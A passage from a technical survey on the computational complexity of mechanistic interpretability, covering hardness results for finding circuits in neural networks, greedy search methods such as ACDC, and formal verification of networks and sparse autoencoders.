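| Sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | W[1]-hard |
| Number of sufficient circuits of a given size | #P-complete | #P-hard | #W[1]-hard |
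| Necessary circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Ablation set | NP-complete | NP-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Clamping set | NP-complete | NP-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Patching set | NP-complete | NP-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | coW[1]-hard |

#W[1] is the counting version of W[1], and coW[1] is related to W[1] as coNP is to NP. W[2] contains W[1], and theorists believe that its hardest problems are harder still.

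An auditor can easily check that a circuit is sufficient for one input, even if the circuit was hard to find. If a developer claims that a circuit of 57 neurons produces a certain output, the auditor can test this by running the circuit once. A claim that no smaller circuit exists is harder to check, because the auditor would have to rule out all the smaller ones.

For robustness, by contrast, only a failure is sure to have a short proof, which is a set of neurons whose removal changes the output. An auditor can still check the local version when the region is small, because the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the region. A region of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and a computer can test them all.

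The counting results matter because a behaviour may have several equally good explanations. If four people are all friends with each other, the network for k = 3 has 12 neurons and four sufficient circuits of 8 neurons, one for each group of three friends. No inner neuron is in all four circuits. An auditor who found one circuit might take it for the whole mechanism and never learn about the others. In general, counting the circuits is at least as hard as finding one.

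### Is a nearly smallest circuit easier to find?

An auditor would usually accept a circuit that is slightly too large. Adolfi and colleagues list most of the optimisation versions, which ask for the smallest set, as inapproximable, but the approximation guarantees their proofs rule out differ from question to question.

For sufficient circuits, they prove that, unless P = NP, no family of fast methods can get as close to the smallest size as the auditor likes (within 10 per cent, 1 per cent and so on). This does not rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

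The results for ablation, clamping and patching are much stronger. No fast method can guarantee finding a set within any fixed multiple of the smallest set's size, even a thousand times, unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable. The proofs use the dominating set problem, which is like choosing the fewest towns for fire stations so that every town has a station or is next to a town that has one. The same kind of guarantee is impossible for necessary circuits unless P = NP.

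The paper also sketches a proof, based on further conjectures, that would rule out three kinds of method that may occasionally fail. One kind is always fast but gives wrong answers in only a small number of cases of each size. This is much stricter than being right most of the time, because the number of possible networks grows exponentially with their size. A method that failed on one network in a million would still fail on an enormous number of them, so the result doesn't rule it out.

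### Why SAT solvers can help with one input but not with all

Finding a sufficient circuit for one input is a problem in NP, so an auditor could translate it into satisfiability (SAT) and use a SAT solver. The formula would have a true-or-false variable for whether to keep each neuron. The rest of the formula would describe how the kept neurons compute the output and limit their number. Adolfi and colleagues suggest this approach but don't test it. For a large model, the formula would have to describe the arithmetic of every neuron.

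A global circuit has to give the right output on every input. With 100 yes-or-no inputs there are about 1.3 × 10^30 cases, far too many to write into a formula. Because the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, there is no other fast way to translate it into such a formula unless Σ₂ᵖ equals NP. An auditor could still alternate between two solvers, one that proposes a circuit and one that looks for an input on which it fails, adding each failure to the first solver's requirements. This works well if a few rounds are enough, but the number of rounds could be exponential.

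The proof of Σ₂ᵖ-completeness uses a problem about lists of rules. Suppose each rule on a hospital's list applies to patients with a certain combination of three symptoms, each present or absent, and together the rules cover every possible patient. The problem is to decide whether the hospital can keep only k of the rules and still cover everyone. As with the control panel and its alarm, even checking a proposed set of k rules may be slow.

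Adolfi and colleagues build a network with three neurons for each symptom, two for each rule and two extra. It outputs 1 if any rule applies, which is true for every patient. If a circuit leaves out any symptom neuron, one of the two extra neurons switches off all the rules for some patients, so a faithful circuit can be smaller than the network only by dropping rules. With 10 symptoms and 40 rules, the network has 112 neurons. It has a globally faithful circuit of 56 neurons exactly when 12 of the rules are enough to cover every patient.

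The example also shows that a behaviour can have a short explanation even when its smallest circuit is hard to find. This network always outputs 1, which is a complete description of its behaviour. Finding the smallest circuit is hard only because a circuit has to consist of the network's own neurons. The theorem therefore doesn't show that finding other kinds of short explanation is equally hard.

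### Which networks and circuits the theorems cover

The theorems describe the worst case, and their proofs use networks with weights hand-picked to encode friendships or rules. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that training might produce networks with a more convenient structure, but they think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

The circuits in the theorems have to match a binary output exactly. Researchers who study language models usually accept an approximate match, such as a circuit that preserves most of the probability of the right next word. Replacing exact choices with continuous ones makes some problems much easier but makes no difference to others. For example, linear programming, the problem of finding the best quantities within a set of linear limits, can be solved quickly if the quantities can be fractions, but is NP-complete if each must be 0 or 1. Adolfi and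 colleagues leave open whether tolerating small errors in the output would make circuits easier to find.

The theorems also assume that the units of a circuit are single neurons. Language models are transformers, which contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results are relevant to anyone looking for circuits of neurons in these models. Many researchers instead use larger units, such as whole layers or attention heads, the components that move information between words. Larger units leave fewer subsets to search, but each unit may do several unrelated things.

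Other researchers have read the result as a limit on exact search, not on circuit discovery in general. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites it for the claim that circuit discovery is "computationally intractable in its naive form", a description that fits the theorems well.

### Do the theorems explain why circuits fail on new inputs?

A circuit often reproduces a model's behaviour on the dataset that researchers used to find it, but fails on other inputs. Researchers call this an interpretability illusion. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the gap in complexity between finding local and global circuits partly explains it. They also discuss ACDC, a popular method that goes through a network and removes each component that has little effect on the behaviour. Because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve NP-hard problems. They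 think it succeeds at finding quasi-minimal circuits, a weaker kind that may include superfluous neurons.

The theorems support only part of this explanation. If P ≠ NP, no fast method always finds the smallest circuit in either version of the problem. The gap between NP and Σ₂ᵖ therefore can't by itself explain why a fast method would succeed on a dataset and fail elsewhere.

Another, simpler explanation is that the test did not require the circuit to work on other inputs. This is why the circuit of Y1 and Y3 in the three-neuron network works on (5, 3) but fails on (1, 7). That network has only eight subsets of neurons, so the failure comes from testing too few inputs rather than from computational hardness.

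Experiments on language models also suggest that the choice of data matters. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study in which the circuits found by EAP-ig changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined a behaviour. More varied prompts might reduce this instability, and the computation needed grows only in proportion to the number of prompts.

Complexity becomes an obstacle when the auditor wants to eliminate the risk that a circuit fails on untested inputs. No finite dataset can guarantee that a circuit works on every input outside it, and finding the smallest circuit with such a guarantee is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This separation between local and global problems has been proved only for sufficient circuits, though Adolfi and colleagues conjecture that it holds for some of the other questions.

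### Explanations made of inputs instead of neurons

An older line of research studies which features of an input explain a decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that uses software to accept or reject papers. The software rejects one paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. These two features are a sufficient reason for the decision, because changing the paper's other features would not alter it.

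For multilayer perceptrons, Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Even checking a proposed reason is coNP-complete. Both tasks are easy for a model with a single neuron, where an auditor can rank the features by how strongly each favours the decision and test the top k. Adolfi and colleagues later showed that finding the smallest reason is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

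Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied the global version, a set of features that determines the decision for every input. An auditor could use it to check whether a lending model ever takes an applicant's gender into account. For neural networks, this turns out to be easier than explaining one decision, which is the reverse of the result for circuits:

| Smallest set | One input | All inputs |
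|---|---|---|
| Neurons (sufficient circuit) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Input features (sufficient reason) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

"One input" means different things in the two rows. A local circuit has to work on a single input, so one run is enough to check it, but a local sufficient reason has to hold for every way of filling in the other features, so it already involves a huge number of inputs.

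The global reason is easier to find because there is only one minimal set. Suppose two different sets of features each determine every decision. An auditor could change all the features outside the first set and then all those outside the second, and the decision would stay the same throughout. So the features that the two sets share are enough to determine every decision. An auditor can therefore start with all the features, check them one at a time in any order, and drop each one that isn't needed, always reaching the same smallest set. With 20 features this takes 20 checks, though each check is a coNP-complete problem.

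A single decision can have many minimal sufficient reasons. Suppose a model outputs "yes" if at least 10 of 20 features are present, and an input has all 20. Any 10 of them are a minimal sufficient reason for the output, so there are 184,756 reasons of the same size.

Circuits lack the property that makes global reasons easy to find, because the neurons shared by two faithful circuits may not be enough to reproduce the behaviour. If two neurons do the same job, for example, an auditor can remove either one but not both. Removing neurons one at a time therefore gives a circuit that depends on the order in which the auditor tries them, and a different order might have given a much smaller one.

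## Which weaker circuits can be found quickly?

Although no fast method can promise the smallest circuit unless P = NP, an auditor can settle for a circuit that is minimal in a weaker sense. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four senses, from weakest to strongest:

- A faithful circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful.
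- It is locally minimal if removing any single component makes it unfaithful.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components, of whatever size, makes it unfaithful.
- It is the smallest possible if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

### Six components and four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that has two yes-or-no inputs, x1 and x2. It combines six components by exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 if an odd number of the values going in are 1:

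- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the network outputs x2. A circuit counts as faithful here if it outputs x2 on all four possible inputs.

| Faithful circuit | Size | Strongest kind of minimality | What stops it from being stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six components | 6 | Quasi-minimal | v6 can go |
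| v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 | 5 | Locally minimal | v2 and v3 can go together |
| v1, v2, v3 | 3 | Locally minimal | v2 and v3 can go together |
| v2, v4 | 2 | Subset-minimal | v1 alone is smaller |
| v1 | 1 | Smallest possible | |

The five-component circuit is locally minimal, although Hadad and colleagues present it as only quasi-minimal. Removing v1 changes the output to 0, removing v2 or v3 changes it to x1 XOR x2, and removing v4 or v5 changes it to x1. Only the full network is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal.

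A locally minimal circuit can be far larger than necessary. Another of their networks takes a number x between 0 and 1. One neuron passes x on unchanged, and the rest form any number of cancelling pairs, in which one neuron adds ReLU(x) and the other subtracts it. With 1,000 pairs, removing any one of the 2,001 neurons changes the output, so the whole network is locally minimal even though a single neuron would be enough.

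Minimality also depends on what counts as a component. The post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that a circuit that isn't minimal can become minimal when researchers divide it into finer parts. In the XOR network, for example, an auditor can remove v2 and v3 if they form a single unit, because that unit contributes nothing, but can't remove either one alone if they are separate units.

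### Three searches and what they cost

All the fast searches are built on a faithfulness test, which removes some of the model's components and compares the remaining circuit's output with the full model's. They differ in how many tests they need and what they guarantee.

Adolfi and colleagues use binary search to find a quasi-minimal circuit. The auditor lists the components in any order and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit is still faithful, the auditor removes half of what is left, and if not, puts half of the removed components back. The full network is faithful and the empty one isn't, so some component on the list must make the circuit unfaithful when it is removed in turn. Each test halves the part of the list that could contain that component.

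A greedy pass tests the components one at a time and permanently removes each one that the circuit can do without. The third search repeats this pass until nothing more can go. For a network with a million edges (connections between components), at 100 tests per second, the costs are:

| Search | Tests for n components | Tests for a million | Time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log₂ n | 20 | 0.2 seconds | Quasi-minimal |
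| One greedy pass | n | 1,000,000 | 2.8 hours | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Repeated passes | at most n(n + 1)/2 | 5 × 10^11 | 160 years | Locally minimal |

The last row is the worst case, in which each pass removes only one component.

The guarantee for a single greedy pass is surprisingly weak, because the pass can turn a quasi-minimal network into a circuit that isn't quasi-minimal. Suppose three components add +2, +1 and −2 to a total, and the model outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. The full total is 1, so the model outputs "yes". A greedy pass that tests the components in this order keeps +2, because removing it would make the total −1, and keeps +1, because removing it would make the total 0. It then removes −2, which raises the total to 3. Either remaining component would now be enough alone, so the circuit has no essential component and isn't quasi-minimal.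 A second pass fixes this by removing +2.

On the XOR network, greedy search always stops at five components, whatever the order and however many passes it makes. Binary search's result depends on the order. It returns the whole network if the list runs from v1 to v6, but only v1, v4 and v5 if the list runs v6, v2, v3, v4, v5, v1, because it then removes v2 and v3 together. On real networks, though, greedy search usually finds smaller circuits. In tests by Hadad and colleagues on a 31-neuron network that recognises handwritten digits, binary search finished first but gave larger circuits.

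An auditor who settles for a quasi-minimal circuit learns of one component that the circuit needs. In a circuit of 10,000 components, the other 9,999 might all be unnecessary. Removing the needed component also might not change what the full model does, because a backup outside the circuit may take over.

A locally minimal circuit has no component that is useless on its own, but it may still contain groups of components that cancel out. Hadad and colleagues prove that none of the three searches always finds a subset-minimal circuit. Adolfi and colleagues list as an open problem whether any fast method can do so, even for a single input.

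### When one pass is enough

Greedy search fails in these examples because adding a component can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. The circuit containing only v1 is faithful, but the circuit containing v1 and v2 is not. A faithfulness test is monotonic if every circuit containing a faithful circuit is also faithful.

With a monotonic test, a single greedy pass always gives a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one, and take any component of the final circuit that the smaller one leaves out. When the search tested that component, everything in the smaller circuit was still present. By monotonicity, the circuit would have been faithful without the component, so the search would have removed it. A million tests are therefore enough for a million edges.

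The resulting circuit can still be larger than the smallest one. If a behaviour can be produced by component A alone or by B and C together, a search that tests A first will remove it and keep B and C. A search that tests B or C first will end with only A.

The network that encoded friendships in the previous section is monotonic for its input of 1. All its non-zero connections are positive, so adding a neuron can only raise the output. Trained networks also have negative weights, and some of their components work against the behaviour under study. For example, GPT-2 small has attention heads that lower the probability of the right answer in a task about names, and adding one to a circuit that was just good enough could make the circuit fail.

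Hadad and colleagues describe a stricter test that is monotonic under certain conditions. The circuit must match the model for every input in a region, and for every set of values that the components outside the circuit could take on inputs from that region or a larger one. Adding a component to the circuit then restricts that component to the value it actually takes, which the test already covered. Each test requires a proof about infinitely many inputs, so it takes far more computation than running the network a few times.

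The argument also requires that any values the components can take separately can occur together. Even the three-neuron network that outputs the larger of two numbers violates this condition, because Y1 and Y2 can each be positive but never at the same time. An auditor would have to check the condition for a trained network before relying on the guarantee.

### How to show that no smaller circuit exists

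Monotonicity also lets an auditor prove that a circuit can't be much smaller. A blocking set is a group of components that overlaps every faithful circuit. Adolfi and colleagues call this a necessary circuit. With a monotonic test, the blocking sets are exactly the groups whose removal from the full model breaks the behaviour, so an auditor can recognise one with a single test.

A circuit is faithful if and only if it includes at least one member of every blocking set, because the components outside an unfaithful circuit form a blocking set that the circuit misses. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest group of components that overlaps every blocking set, known as a minimum hitting set. Finding one is NP-complete, but Hadad and colleagues note that modern solvers often do so quickly.

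Their algorithm searches for blocking sets of one component, then two, then three, and uses a solver to find the minimum hitting set of those found so far. Any faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each of these sets, so the size of the minimum hitting set is a lower bound on the size of the circuit.

The ten-neuron network from the previous section, with friendships 12, 13, 23 and 34, shows how the bound improves. Removing the input neuron, the output neuron, or the neuron for person 1, 2 or 3 changes the output. Every faithful circuit must therefore contain these five neurons, so the first bound is 5. The next round tests pairs of the remaining neurons. Removing any two friendships changes the output, and so does removing person 4 along with friendship 12, 13 or 23. The smallest hitting set now has eight neurons, the original five and the three friendships of the triangle.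 It passes the faithfulness test, so it is the smallest circuit. The search took 21 tests (10 of single neurons, 10 of pairs and one of the final circuit), whereas the network has 1,024 subsets.

For the 31-neuron digit network, Hadad and colleagues searched only for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which required testing at most 4,991 removals. In some runs, the size of the greedy circuit matched the lower bound. If the test is monotonic, this proves that no smaller circuit exists.

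The method slows down when a behaviour has many backups, because breaking the behaviour then means removing all of them at once. Large blocking sets take a lot of computation to find because there are so many candidates. A network with a million edges has about 1.7 × 10^17 groups of three edges. An auditor can always stop early, but then gets only a lower bound on the smallest size.

### ACDC, a greedy search on language models

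ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced, is a greedy pass over the edges of a language model. It works as follows:

1. Researchers choose prompts that produce a behaviour, and similar "corrupted" prompts that don't. They also choose a threshold τ.
2. The program runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores the activations.
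3. Starting at the output and working backwards, it takes each edge in turn and replaces what the edge carries with the stored value from the corrupted prompt.
4. It measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
5. If the divergence has grown by less than τ, the edge stays out. Otherwise the program restores it.

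In one early experiment, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. In another experiment, the model had to infer that Mary gave the milk to John. An eight-minute run on one graphics processor found nine attention heads, all among the 26 that researchers had identified by hand.

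It missed the other 17 heads, including those that lower the probability of the right name. With a much lower threshold, Conmy and colleagues recovered some of these, but the circuit grew to 443 edges and included many heads that the earlier research had not reported. They also warn that the hand-made circuits are imperfect standards because they may contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones.

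Adolfi and colleagues' view that ACDC finds quasi-minimal circuits slightly overstates what it guarantees. A greedy pass is certain to reach a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, but the circuit it ends with may not be one, as the example with +2, +1 and −2 shows. An auditor has to test a component of the final circuit again to know that it is essential.

ACDC doesn't guarantee a fixed level of faithfulness either, because τ limits how much each removal can add to the divergence, not the total. The run on the task with names used a τ of 0.0575, so nine removals that each added 0.05 would all have passed. Together they would have added 0.45, slightly more than the 0.44 divergence of the circuit found by hand.

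*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested six published circuits for minimality and other criteria. Those that researchers had built into a model did well, but those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

### Why greedy search misses backups

If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, greedy search removes the first one it tests and keeps the second. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a toy transformer in which two attention heads fed such an "or" gate. ACDC found only one of the heads. The resulting circuit is faithful and small, but an auditor who disabled it to remove a dangerous ability would leave the backup working.

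In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues recover the backups by also running the search in reverse, starting from the corrupted run and restoring the original activations. Restoring either branch of an "or" gate brings the behaviour back, so the reverse search finds both branches. However, it finds only part of an "and" gate, where every branch is needed. Running both searches covers both kinds of gate and takes roughly twice the work.

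They tested this on GPT-2 small with the task about names. Removing one edge that the comparison had classed as part of an "or" gate changed the output little, but removing two changed it much more. The classification is reliable only if the two searches return circuits of similar size. Otherwise, edges that contribute independently can look like parts of a gate.

### Other questions with fast answers

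Adolfi and colleagues prove that neurons that respond to a concept can also be found quickly. The auditor looks for neurons whose activation reaches a threshold on every example that contains the concept and on no example that lacks it. With 1,000 pictures of dogs and 1,000 other pictures, 2,000 runs are enough to check every neuron. But a match shows only that the neuron's activation correlates with the concept on those pictures. The auditor can then ablate each neuron found and see whether the behaviour changes, and the problem remains tractable with this step added.

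Binary search also works for patching. Suppose an auditor wants to find neurons that make a model refuse. Patching every neuron with its activation from a refused request produces a refusal, and patching none leaves the model's answers unchanged. Binary search between these extremes finds a set of neurons that makes the model refuse every request on a list, but no longer does so if one particular neuron is left out. The search doesn't limit the size of the set, which may include most of the network.

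An auditor can also extend the robustness check on a small region from one input to all possible inputs, but this is tractable only if the number of input variables is small too. With 20 suspect neurons, there are 1,350 ways to remove up to three of them. With 20 yes-or-no input variables, testing each removal on every possible input takes about a million runs, or 1.4 billion for all the removals. The auditor also has to choose the suspect neurons beforehand, and learns nothing about backups that depend on neurons outside that region.

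## What does it cost to prove an explanation holds on every input?

An auditor can test every input only if a network has a small number of yes-or-no inputs. Most networks take continuous values, such as the brightness of a pixel, so even a tiny region contains infinitely many inputs. To show that a circuit matches its model throughout a region, an auditor needs a verifier, a program that either proves a property for the whole region or finds a counterexample. Researchers developed verifiers mainly to check whether slightly altering a picture can change how a network classifies it, but the same programs can test explanations.

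### Why verifying a ReLU network is hard

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network breaks a given rule on some input in a given region, where linear inequalities describe both the rule and the region. They also introduced Reluplex, an early verifier for this problem. Running the network once is enough to check a counterexample. Proving that no counterexample exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete, so there may be no short proof.

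The problem is hard because a small network can encode a logical formula. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks that do this with a single hidden layer. Suppose 1 means true, 0 means false, and the formula includes the condition "x1 or not x2 or x3". The neuron ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3) outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. The network has one such neuron for each condition, so when every input is 0 or 1, the sum of their outputs is zero only if the whole formula is true. Inputs can also be fractions, which have no logical meaning. To rule these out, a second sum adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) for every variable, which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Any input that makes both sums zero therefore makes the formula true. For 100 variables and 500 conditions, 700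 hidden neurons are enough.

### Bounding and branching

A ReLU neuron passes its input total on unchanged if the total is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once a verifier has determined which of these each neuron does, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. Most verifiers therefore start by calculating lower and upper bounds on each neuron's total over the input region. If both bounds are positive or both are negative, the neuron behaves the same way on every input in the region.

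In the three-neuron network that outputs the larger of two numbers, suppose x1 is between 4 and 6 and x2 is between 1 and 3. The difference x1 − x2 is then between 1 and 5, so Y1 is always on and Y2 is always off, and Y3 is always on too. The output is therefore ½(x1 − x2 + x1 + x2) = x1, which is the larger number, and this short calculation proves the explanation for infinitely many pairs.

Now let x1 range from 2 to 6 and x2 from 1 to 5. Y1 and Y2 are both undecided, and simple bounds show only that the output is between 1.5 and 9.5, although its true range is 2 to 6. The bounds are loose because they allow Y1 and Y2 to be large at the same time. The verifier then branches, treating the two states of Y1 as separate cases, which are enough to complete the proof. If Y1 is on, x1 is larger, so Y2 is off and the output is x1. If Y1 is off, the output is x2.

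With 30 undecided neurons there are 2^30, or about a billion, combinations of on and off. Checking them all at a million per second takes 18 minutes, but with 60 undecided neurons it would take more than 36,000 years. Good verifiers seldom need to check every combination, since fixing one neuron's state often determines others, and tight bounds can settle a whole branch at once. Still, the number of undecided neurons matters more than the size of the network, because verification is fixed-parameter tractable in that number.

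A smaller region usually leaves fewer neurons undecided. The number also depends on how the network carries out its calculation. Ladner and colleagues' program Relusplitter rewrites a network to have more undecided neurons while computing exactly the same function. Two models with identical behaviour can therefore differ greatly in how much computation it takes to prove anything about them.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

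Developers of verifiers compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

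The upper end of that range is a little misleading because VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, accounted for only 18 questions, and some of those let just a single pixel vary. Most of the benchmarks used networks with fewer than 10 million parameters. Bounding without branching also had limited success. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that only searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds, found only 544 proofs.

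The best verifier can fail to reach an answer even on much smaller networks. One of the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about six image classifiers, each query covering slight changes to one picture. Although the classifiers had been trained with the aim of making them provably robust, 2,994 queries were unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. For one type of classifier, widening the network raised the share of unresolved queries from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent.

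An auditor also has to trust the verifier. The competition requires tools to give a counterexample when they answer that a property fails, but not yet a checkable proof when they answer that it holds. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-place tool and one from the winner. Two people built the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

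### What is known about transformers

Language models are transformers, and much less is known about verifying them. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it. They ask whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. Most properties an auditor might want to verify are at least as hard as this, and the answer depends on the assumptions:

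- If the text can be any length and the transformer calculates with unlimited precision, the problem is undecidable. No program can answer correctly for every such transformer, however long it runs.
- If the text has at most n words, the problem is NP-complete, measuring the work against n and the size of the transformer.
- If the text can be any length but the transformer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, the problem is decidable but NEXPTIME-hard. NEXPTIME includes problems whose solutions can be exponentially long, so even reading one may take exponential time.

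NEXPTIME is provably larger than NP, so the last of these results rules out a fast general method even if P = NP. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends to only one position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, so the decision can require exponential memory.

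Real language models have a maximum input length, so the NP-complete case is closest to an actual audit. The search is still huge, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^4699 prompts of 1,000 words. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), only a few works address the verification of transformers, and nobody has yet explored general conditions under which it is decidable.

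Most experiments have been small. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses two image transformers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow because larger ones were too difficult. Another benchmark covers dangerous medical questions and people asking whether they are talking to a machine. The network to be verified is a classifier of about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that supplies its input.

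### Placing a circuit beside its model

Verifiers answer questions about one network, but faithfulness is a comparison between two. Hadad and colleagues get around this by copying the circuit and placing the copy beside the full model, with the same input going to both. In the copy, every component outside the circuit stays at zero. The verifier treats the pair as one larger network and tries to prove that

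|circuit(z) − model(z)| ≤ δ

for every input z in the region, where δ is the largest difference the auditor will accept.

For example, the circuit of Y1 and Y3 differs from the three-neuron network by ½ ReLU(x2 − x1). If x1 is between 4 and 6 and x2 is between 1 and 3, the difference is always zero. If x2 is between 3 and 5 instead, the difference can reach 0.5, at the input (4, 5). Over this second range, the circuit passes with δ = 0.5 but fails with δ = 0.1.

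Hadad and colleagues used greedy search to find circuits in four networks, with two versions of the faithfulness test. The sampling version ran each candidate circuit on three inputs. The other version required a proof that the circuit was faithful on every input close to those three. Each pixel could change by up to 0.01 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 0.015 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the circuit's score for the correct answer had to stay within 2 points of the model's. They then used the verifier to check how many circuits from each search were faithful throughout the region.

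| Network's task | Components | Sampling: time | Sampling: robust | Proof: time | Proof: robust | Average size (sampling, proof) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 100% | 16.5, 19.2 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 612 s | 100% | 12.6, 15.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 991 s | 100% | 28.9, 29.6 |
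| Steering an aircraft on the ground (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 180 s | 100% | 5.8, 6.8 |

These figures leave out the 1 to 5 per cent of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee added fewer than three filters to the average circuit, but finding a circuit took about 13,000 times as long with it.

Sampling's failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues also tried a test in which the correct digit only had to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up. Under that test, 73 per cent of the sampled circuits were robust, compared with 19.2 per cent under the usual one. Many of the failures under the usual test were therefore shifts in a score that would not have changed the answer.

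Larger input regions make the explanation less useful as well as slower to prove. When the pixels of a digit could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the proven circuits contained an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons.

All four networks are tiny by current standards; the one for digits has 10,479 parameters. At the CIFAR-10 rate of about 41 seconds per component, testing the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small would take about two weeks, so the number of proofs alone would not rule out applying the method to a language model. But each proof would involve a far larger network that uses attention heads, which verifiers handle poorly.

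### Do feature explanations survive a paraphrase?

Proofs about language models become feasible when they cover one layer at a time. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply verification to replacement networks, which stand in for part of a model and are easier to read. They study sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features, and transcoders, which imitate the output of one of the model's multilayer perceptrons. An auditor who reads features to see what a model is doing is reading the replacement network, so it matters whether that network agrees with the part of the model it replaces.

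They first tested how stable the features are in five families of small open models: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a version of Qwen. For each sentence, they compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase, and measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. When the paraphrase replaced a single word with a synonym, the overlap averaged over layers was 0.37 to 0.79, which means about 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed in the top 20. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.13 and 0.54, or about 5 to 14 features.

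These figures probably overstate the effect of real paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for a set of paraphrases, drew the smallest box containing them all, and searched the box for the point where the features changed most. In GPT-2, with 768 activations per layer, two paraphrases can define a box with 2^768 corners, most of which may not match the activations of any sentence. Their main example is a sentence asking how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, and the paraphrase only changes "someone" to "somebody". They found a point in the box at which all four biological features dropped out of the top eight, but this doesn't show that the sentence with "somebody" would hide those features from an auditor.

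Each proof bounds the largest difference, anywhere in the box, between a replacement network and the part of the model it imitates. The verifier supplies an upper bound, and an attack that searches for points where the difference is large supplies a lower one. The calculation is manageable because a replacement network has only one nonlinear layer, which the verifier can enclose between linear bounds and fold into a single matrix. A typical sentence took 1.4 minutes per layer on a laptop, and the method also worked on a Llama autoencoder with 131,072 features.

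For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier typically proved that no activation differed from the model's by more than 1. The proven bounds were much larger at later layers. The differences that the attack found also grew, so loose bounds cannot fully explain the increase.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the range of differences the verifier could not exclude. This made the certified bound about 90 per cent tighter and cut the average number of active features from 74 to 14. The bound was still loose, with a median of about 50 for boxes that typically reached only 0.7 from their centre. Retraining made the bound nearly three times worse for very small boxes, which reached 0.01 from their centre.

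The method can also prove that particular features stay in the top 20. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. At layer 6, this held for only 2 or 3 of the 20 features, even after retraining. That count is a guaranteed minimum, so more may stay in practice.

The replacement network accounts for only part of this. GPT-2 itself changes its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of the single-word paraphrases, and a faithful explanation should change when the model's computation does. Ladner and Althoff therefore think it reasonable to attribute the low number of guaranteed features to the model's own fragility.

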